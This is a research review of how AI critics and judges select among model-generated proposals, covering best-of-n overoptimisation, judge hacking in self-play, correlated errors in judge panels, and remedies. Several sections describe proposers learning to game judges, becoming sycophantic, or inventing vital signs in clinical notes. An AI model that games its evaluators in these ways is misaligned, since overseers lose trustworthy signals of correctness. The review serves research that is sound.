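# Robustness of AI critics in selecting among AI-generated proposals

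## Proposers, critics and judges

An AI critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. Many AI systems now produce several answers, plans or research ideas for one task, have other models criticise them, and keep the candidate that fares best. The usual reason is a shortage of expert readers. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running a Google DeepMind mathematics agent on 700 open problems. They had far too few experts to read 700 attempted solutions, so an AI judge first narrowed these down to 212. Such a judge is an imperfect measure of correctness, and selecting strongly on an imperfect measure tends to pick out cases where the measure is wrong. Critics might remove this problem, or they might have the same one.

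The procedure is much the same everywhere. Someone sets a task, such as proving a theorem or fixing a bug. One or more models, the proposers, generate candidates. Critics read the candidates and state what is wrong with them. A judge, either a model or a person, then scores each candidate or gives a verdict on it, often with access to the critiques. Finally, the system acts on one candidate by sending the answer, executing the plan or, during training, rewarding the proposer that wrote it.

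Real systems often merge these roles, and papers use different names for them (verifier, selector, jury, reward model). In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a proposer suggests several possible actions at every step of a task, and an off-the-shelf language model acts as both critic and judge by reasoning about the actions and picking the one that the system executes. By contrast, *Reward Engine* (2026) has a critic and a three-member jury. Each round produces three candidates, the critic comments on one of them, and the jury members rank everything produced so far. The system keeps the candidate written from the task alone unless another one ranks strictly above it with no known regression. Aletheia, the agent that Feng and colleagues used, has a generator, a verifier that looks for flaws, and a reviser. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the whole loop as powered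 by Gemini Deep Think, so one underlying model proposes, criticises and judges.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists three sources of criticism: the same model under a different prompt, a separate model, or a tool such as a test suite. The source affects how much the criticism helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions, and had models judge their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Judging their own answers helped least, and stronger problem-solvers did no better at it. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the proposer's answers resembled their own. Part of the explanation may be that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving, so another check adds little. Phrases such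 as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but only 1–2% of Llama 3's. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current frontier systems is uncertain.

### The open agency model

*The Open Agency Model*, an essay by Eric Drexler in circulation by February 2023, gives the clearest statement of what people hope to get from this division of labour. Drexler starts from the fact that generative models produce many different outputs for a prompt, most of which are discarded. He suggests that a large undertaking could work the same way. Generative models would write diverse plans on request, diverse critics would help select among them, and separate agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Drexler was arguing against a picture in which one powerful agent plans and acts on its own goals, so that safety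 depends on getting those goals right.

Each handover is supposed to add some protection. The model that writes a plan does not execute it. Other components must be able to read the plan's description, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. Nobody has to trust any single model completely, because others check its work. In his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, humans choose with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. He argues that diversity among the systems would make collusion hard.

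Drexler cautions in the essay that his model describes roles and relationships, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One very capable model could fill any or all of the roles, and elsewhere he describes language models as readily able to play diverse roles. Making a model the critic determines whose work it reads, but not whether it can find the flaw.

Some readers of the essay were unconvinced. One argued that choosing the best of four billion proposals adds only 32 bits of information, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task runs to kilobytes, so nearly everything in the chosen plan, good or bad, comes from the proposer. The same reader suggested comparing two proposals at a time and feeding each verdict back to the proposer, which would supply about two billion bits over the same number of proposals. This seems right, but feedback with enough information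 to shape a plan in detail can also fit the plan to the judge's mistakes.

### Proxies, pressure and training

A judge's score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people really want. To find out how good a proxy is, researchers need ground truth, an independent check of whether a proposal is correct, such as hidden tests for a program or a known answer to a question. Most measurements of AI judges therefore come from tasks where ground truth makes the judge unnecessary, and people then apply the results to tasks that need a judge.

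Even in mathematics, ground truth can be hard to establish. Human graders could reach a verdict on 200 of the 212 solutions that Aletheia's verifier passed. They found 63 of the 200 (31.5%) technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) also addressed the problem that Paul Erdős, who posed the conjectures, had evidently meant. The other 50 correct solutions answered a misreading or a faulty transcription of the problem, which often made it trivial. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, would not have caught these mistakes.

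Optimisation pressure is how hard a system selects proposals, or trains the proposer, to score well on the proxy. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n, which draws n proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. The pressure grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-n doesn't change the proposer, so a wrong answer that fools the judge has to turn up by chance among the n draws.

Training removes that restriction. Reinforcement learning adjusts the proposer so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent, so if a trick raises scores, the next batch of proposals will contain more of it. In a post from the GPT-3 period, OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, it could typically push reinforcement learning about as far as best-of-n would go with n around 60,000 before true quality began to fall.

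Developers also fine-tune proposers on answers that have passed a judge, so the judge's errors become training examples. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that these errors are concentrated on the hardest problems. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Critics can also be trained, which requires a proxy for the quality of their critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three such proxies. The first scores the critique alone, the second checks only whether the revised answer is better than the first draft, and the third considers the critique and revision together.

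### One hundred proposals

A judge's true-positive rate is the share of correct proposals it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong proposals it accepts. For example, if 20 of 100 proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 18 correct proposals and 24 wrong ones. A random pick from these 42 is correct 43% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick from all 100.

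The judge accepted 18 correct proposals and rejected 56 wrong ones out of 100, so its accuracy was 74%, yet fewer than half of the proposals it selected are correct. A judge that rejected everything would reach 80% accuracy on this pool and select nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore measure verifier gain, the share of accepted proposals that are correct minus the share of all proposals that are correct. Here it is 23 percentage points. In their experiments, verifier gain predicted well how much a proposer improved when it kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The judge's accuracy alone was not a reliable predictor.

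Drawing more proposals does not raise the 43%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that when a system picks at random among accepted proposals, its success rate levels off at the share of accepted proposals that are correct. With ten independent draws at the rates of the example, at least one proposal is correct 89% of the time, but the pick is correct only about 43% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap. The problem is worse on hard tasks with few correct proposals, where people would most like help from critics. If only 2 of the 100 proposals were correct, about 6% of those the same judge accepted would be correct.

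The invented rates are not far from measured ones. Iyengar reports that a pool of eight language-model judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, so the figures are already dated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such measurements, cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on the same benchmark. According to the survey, model judges mostly lean towards accepting answers, but some lean towards rejecting them. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Neither rate is known for Aletheia, because Feng and colleagues report grades only for the answers that passed.

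A critic affects selection by changing these rates. Suppose it points out flaws that the judge would have missed, and the false-positive rate falls from 30% to 10%. The judge now accepts 18 correct and 8 wrong proposals, so 69% of the accepted proposals are correct. A critic that raises persuasive but spurious objections will cause the judge to reject correct proposals too.

Suppose the proposers learn, through training against the judge, to write wrong answers that pass 90% of the time. The judge still accepts 18 correct proposals, but it now also accepts 72 wrong ones. Only 20% of the 90 accepted proposals are correct, so selection does no better than a blind pick. Meanwhile, the approval rate has risen from 42% to 90%, which would look like a large improvement to anyone tracking only that rate. This is judge hacking, a gain in the judge's approval without a matching gain in correctness,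 and it can happen without any intent on the proposer's part.

The example depends on the false-positive rate changing with the proposer, which also happens in practice. Iyengar took short programs that had passed a fixed set of tests and checked them against a more thorough set. The fixed tests had passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The comparison involved no training against the tests; the stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch. Such differences can sometimes be corrected. Iyengar also studied 19 reward models that score answers to mathematics problems. For 16 of them, a stronger proposer's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often, but the difference disappeared once Iyengar re-tuned the threshold for each proposer. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to re-tune, and re-tuning requires new answers of known correctness,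 which are scarce in the fields where people most want AI judges.

A good average on past proposals is thus weak evidence about future ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which a model can serve as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below some bound for every strategy a proposer might use. Most applications may not need that much, but the standard identifies what to measure, which is the false-positive rate after proposers have had the chance to adapt to both the critic and the judge. If a critic lowers that rate to 10% and it stays near there as proposers adapt, AI critics remove much of the danger of optimising an imperfect measure. If the rate climbs back towards 90%, the critic has become another imperfect measure that proposers can exploit.

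## Picking the best of many answers with an imperfect scorer

Best-of-n leaves the proposer unchanged, so the judge only has to rank a correct answer above the wrong ones in the same pool. Even so, in early experiments, enlarging the pool eventually made the selected answers worse.

### A verifier for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to choose among solutions to problems from GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school-level word problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem and labelled each one by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions per problem and the system returned the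 one with the highest score. A solution-writing model and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered only once.

The system solved more problems as the pool grew to about 400 solutions per problem, then fewer as it grew further. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search finds "adversarial" solutions, which are wrong but which the verifier scores highly. They also suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics, since even a verifier much smaller than the proposer worked well.

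An invented example produces a curve of the same shape. Suppose 1% of proposals are misleading, meaning they are wrong but get the top score. Another 20% are correct and score just below the top, and the other 79% are wrong and score low. The chance that a pool of n proposals holds at least one misleading proposal is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% at n = 4, 63% at n = 100 and 98% at n = 400. Best-of-n succeeds if the pool holds a correct proposal and no misleading one, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ. The success rate rises from 20% for a single draw to 57% at n = 4 and peaks at 83% at n = 14, then falls to 37% at n = 100 and 2% at n = 400.

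The misleading 1% lowers the success rate this much because it outranks every correct proposal. If correct proposals also got the top score, and the system picked at random among the ties, success would level off at 20/21, or about 95%. The real verifier's curve peaked much later than the example's, so solutions that outranked all the correct ones must have been much rarer than 1 in 100.

Cobbe and colleagues improved on picking the single top solution by taking a vote among several of the highest-ranked ones. With 100 solutions, it worked best to use the top three to five, and with 3,200, about the top 30. Voting helps in the example because the pool of 400 holds about 4 misleading proposals and 80 correct ones, so about 26 of the top 30 are correct and give the same number. However, voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for research plans. It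 also fails if the proposer makes the same mistake often enough for the wrong answer to win the vote.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected the answers with the highest proxy scores and checked their gold scores. As they selected from more answers, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

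To measure how hard a method selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the proposer's original distribution. For best-of-n they give it as

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The formula follows from a short calculation. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the share of the proposer's answers that score below it. Best-of-n makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the formula.

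The formula is exact if two draws never tie, which requires that the proposer never write the same answer twice. Otherwise it gives an upper limit on the divergence. If the proposer always writes the same answer, or the judge gives every answer the same score, best-of-n changes nothing and the true divergence is zero for any n.

For n = 4 the formula gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, and for n = 64 it gives 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, so a pool sixteen times larger applies about five times the pressure. The largest pools in the experiment held 60,000 answers, which gives about 10 nats.

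With d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve deserves some trust because the researchers chose its form using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for pools of up to 60,000. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gold score peaked at n = 32 (2.5 nats), the gain would be gone at roughly n = 60,000 (10 nats). Overshooting the best pool size by a factor of two or three therefore loses little of the gain.

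Larger proxy models and more training data both raised the peak gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve or damage the gold score, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score.

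All these models belonged to the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and pools of up to 8,192 answers. They found that the peak gold score grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory assumes normally distributed rewards and implies that squaring M, for example from 600 to 360,000, raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

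The theory also gives a rule for pool size. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, this means n can grow roughly in proportion to M. A smaller pool doesn't make full use of what the proxy has learned, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

### Why the largest errors matter

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then raises the expected true value by a fixed amount, which Gao and colleagues give as the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If value and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 6 points above average is on average 3 points better than average, and the other 3 points are error. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so picking the top scorer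 from a larger set of answers keeps helping.

Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. For instance, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for large t, one answer in 100 has an error above 10, while a normally distributed true value with a standard deviation of 1 almost never gets that far from its average. In a large enough pool, the highest-scoring answer almost certainly has a huge error. Since the error is independent of the true value, this answer is on average no better than a random one. Selecting from a small pool still helps, but as n grows the gain shrinks towards zero, even though the winning score keeps rising.

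Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call this outcome *Catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to their paper's subtitle, penalising divergence from the original model during training does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

The normal model cannot explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute the drop mainly to errors that depend on the kind of answer. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. Strong selection then picks answers longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. Such errors are worse than independent ones because they can make the selected answer's true quality lower than that of an answer picked at random.

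Many AI judges give scores on a scale that stops at 100, so their errors cannot have an infinite tail. The quality of the answer picked from a large pool then depends on what share of the answers scored at the very top of the scale are good. A judge's average error is a poor guide to that share, because it mostly reflects answers that would never be selected from a large pool.

### Good on average, poor at choosing

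Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that an LLM judge chose poorly among just four candidates, far too few for overoptimisation to be the likely cause. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had two answers from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model under a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a stored reference score served as the true value.

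Over all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But picking the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would achieve, a share Landesberg calls "recovery". The judge found the best of the four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

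The correlation is misleading because it mixes the judge's ability to recognise which prompts get good answers with its ability to compare answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that recognises this will agree with the reference scores overall, but that doesn't help it choose among four answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

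In an extreme case, one prompt has two answers worth 80 and 90, and another has two worth 20 and 30. A judge that gives 85 to both answers to the first prompt and 25 to both answers to the second has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, but its recovery is zero because it scores both answers to each prompt the same.

Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this, since it leaves their order unchanged. When Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to match the reference scores better, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery did not improve. An easier test can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

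#### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, and the system had to pick among them at random. Under an idealised model with normally distributed scores and no ties, recovery equals the correlation within a prompt, so recovery here would be 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from that model.

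Asking the judge to compare two answers directly avoids most ties. In a separate audit of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 either scored the two answers separately or compared them and picked the better one. Direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Where separate scoring had produced a tie but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 picked the better answer 78.5% of the time by direct comparison, so it could often detect differences that its separate scores didn't reflect. The results for both methods are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

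The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared every answer with every other. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% of the possible gain with separate scores but only 12% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 80% with separate scores and 69% with comparisons. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to test a judging format on pools of the size the system will actually use.

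#### Other judges and the reference scores

Landesberg also tried five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

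Every judge's overall correlation was higher than its correlation within prompts, but the best judge recovered more than three times as much as the worst. GPT-5's poor result in the main test, 21%, is therefore weak evidence about the best judges available now. It is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 80% on 40 prompts. The 21% is more useful as an illustration of how an overall correlation can mislead than as a measure of GPT-5's ability to select answers.

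The reference scores are another weak point, because Landesberg took them from an earlier project. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used very similar data, with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five sources of answers, and its reference scores came from GPT-5. If the later study reused those scores, it measured agreement with a model's opinion rather than people's. Landesberg acknowledges that the stored scores are only proxies for quality.

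A test on 512 mathematics problems with known answers suggests that the issue isn't just an artefact of these scores. The correlation within a problem was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The overall correlation was 0.38, so it exaggerated the judge's usefulness less than it did on the chatbot data. Most of the variation was between answers to the same problem, so differences between problems couldn't inflate the overall correlation as much.

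In practice, all n answers usually come from one proposer. Landesberg tested this in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers to each from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2%. The 2% is very uncertain with so few prompts, but someone who saw only the correlation would have had no reason to expect recovery that low.

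### Choosing which answers to check

Developers can repair a judge by having experts label some answers and correcting the judge where it disagrees with them. But a random sample will contain few of the rare answers that fool the judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling to find them. This method starts from the answers that a proposer would give after optimisation against the current judge, and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. Experts label a sample of these answers, and developers correct the judge before optimising against it. The theory assumes that the judge's scores are fairly close to the truth, which the researchers admit can't usually be verified.

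The first experiment used a small model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for the physicians, labelled only eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's scoring instructions. When the eight notes were ordinary outputs of the proposer, training against the corrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra also rated the quality of the notes, which barely changed from before training (0.658 against 0.651), so the method prevented harm more than it improved the notes.

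The second experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. On its own, the proposer gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after the researchers corrected the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers, but it was 2.1% when they used 256 labels from envelope sampling.

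Neither experiment selected answers by best-of-n, so the remedy is untested for that simple case. The sycophancy experiment comes close because it only reweighted a fixed proposer's answers according to the judge's scores. Aouad and colleagues found that this kind of reweighting follows the same scaling law as best-of-n. The earlier invented example also suggests that the remedy would work for best-of-n. An expert would find about one misleading proposal among 100 random ones, but about 98 among the winners of 100 pools of 400 proposals each. Labelling a small number of winners from large pools should therefore expose a judge's worst errors. A correction based on those labels should last as long as the proposer stays fixed.

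## Training a model against a judge that has no answer key

Training a proposer against a judge increases the frequency of mistakes that the judge misses. The danger is greatest when the judge is reference-free, meaning that it is given the question and the proposal but no known correct answer. Developers mostly use such judges where no answer key exists, so it is also hard for them to notice when training has gone wrong.

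### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a task that has an answer key but hid the key from the judge. The task was GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems on which Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both wrote and judged the answers, an arrangement known as self-play. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored every answer between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Zhou then paired passing and failing answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the passing answer more probable relative to the failing one.

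A separate script compared final answers with the key. Its results never entered a prompt or affected training, so the model could not adapt to them. If the judge's approval rises but accuracy on this hidden check does not, the model is hacking the judge.

On the 1,319 test questions, the judge approved 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% after, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The post-training figures are averages over three similar runs. Runs of five rounds gave similar results, with approval near 90% and no clear change in accuracy.

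A Qwen3 model of this size can solve most GSM8K problems, but this one got only a fifth right because Zhou switched off its reasoning mode and asked for only a short structured answer. Zhou did this deliberately, to get many wrong answers on a task where the correct answers are rarely in dispute. The headline figures are therefore for a proposer performing well below its ability.

To confirm that the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the difference between approval and accuracy barely changed.

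The wrong answers had become more convincing. When Zhou gave the original, untrained judge wrong answers from before and after training, it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding doesn't explain the result. They were neatly set out but arithmetically wrong.

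The effect doesn't appear in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both proposer and judge. Approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two, and accuracy stayed flat in all five. Whether two rounds of training expose a judge's weakness seems to depend partly on chance.

### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Let a be the proposer's accuracy, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. Out of all answers, the judge approves a share a·t that are correct and a share (1 − a)·f that are wrong. Subtracting the accuracy a from the total gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

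gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and t was 0.964, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51. After training, it was 0.735. More than two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before training, because the judge was lenient.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. Then f and t are both 1, and the gap is 1 − a. This limit only restates that approval cannot exceed 100%, but it helps show where a large gap is possible. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, the gap can be at most 10 points. For Zhou's handicapped model the limit was 79 points, and training produced a gap nearly that large.

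Zhou's controls are consistent with this. With reasoning switched on, the same model got 84% right on GSM-Plus, a related set of word problems, and the gap after self-play was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were correct. But the gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In the GSM-Plus run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because there were few wrong answers. That 54% is the relevant figure for someone who wants help with the problems the proposer gets wrong.

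A large gap doesn't require an artificial handicap or any training either. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, with reasoning on, and judge them itself. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from 16, the difference was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge is more likely to find a program it approves in a larger pool, and on a hard problem that program will usually be wrong.

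The wording of the judge's instructions mattered as much as the programs. For the same pools of 16, a Llama judge with a strict prompt had an approval rate 11 points below the share of selections that were correct, while with a lenient prompt its approval rate was 72 points above that share. Best-of-n also produced a 35-point gap on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though about a third of those answers had no readable final result.

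Training on a judge's approval can also work, at least for a while. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and let it write out its solutions in full. The reward depended on the probability the model assigned to the reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching the result of training on the answer key. Accuracy collapsed only after training continued far beyond that point, while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were formulaic and full of assurances that the answer had to be correct.

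This result probably differs from Zhou's because of what each proposer was able to improve. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of GSM8K when Zhou let it work out its own answers, so Rentschler and Roberts could reward an ability that the base model already largely had. Zhou's proposer had no room to reason, so the easiest way for it to gain approval was to make its mistakes more convincing. A proposer at the limit of its ability on a hard research problem may be in much the same position.

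### Judges from different families

If the weakness were specific to one judge, judges from other developers should catch the errors. Zhou had several models re-judge the proposer's answers without further training. The last row of the table shows a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which accepts an answer only if all three models accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Correct answers accepted after training |
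|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the proposer itself) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 64% |

The proposer had trained only against itself, yet every judge accepted more of its wrong answers after training. The panel accepted 64% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. If a proposer is right 20% of the time, about 23% of the answers that pass such a panel are correct, which is hardly better than picking an answer at random. The table shows the run in which training did the least damage. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers.

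Correlated errors explain only part of this. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). The panel failed mainly because two of its members accepted almost everything, so it was barely stricter than Llama alone.

#### The shared-plausibility argument

Zhou also argues that adding more judges of this kind cannot solve the problem. Suppose all reference-free judges respond to the same quality, how plausible an answer looks. In an invented example, half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of them. The other half look poor, and each judge accepts 10%. Each judge therefore has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, three such judges would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three all accept 36.5% because they tend to accept the same ones.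 If training then teaches the proposer to make all its wrong answers look plausible, the panel accepts 73% of them, even without any coordination between the models.

The argument also covers majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote in favour never counts against a proposal. It assumes that a single shared quality drives the judges' verdicts, that each judge is more likely to accept a proposal as that quality rises, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. The argument depends most on the first assumption, which is also the most doubtful. If one judge checks a proposal's arithmetic and another checks whether it answers the question, the proposal could look good to one and bad to the other.

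Training against the panel itself suggests that the assumption was accurate enough in this case. With unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four judges from different families, the reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still eventually collapsed.

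#### How many opinions a panel contains

Judges share errors even when nobody is optimising against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. With φ for the average correlation between two judges' errors, the effective number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

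k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two related datasets the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The correct label in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less severe figure, with ten open-weight models worth 3.5 independent judges. It also found that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. A panel is worth more than one judge but much less than its size suggests. Training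 against the panel can reduce its value further, because training favours answers that the judges get wrong together.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

All these judges read the proposal before forming their own view. Telling a judge to redo the calculation didn't help much. Qwen3-4B, given that instruction, still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from Zhou's trained proposer. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposal, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the proposal throughout.

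A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B got about 7% of the problems wrong, and two wrong answers seldom match, which explains a false-positive rate well below 7%. The 71.9% rate is about ten times this limit, so the judge that was only told to redo the calculation cannot have been working independently of the answer it was shown.

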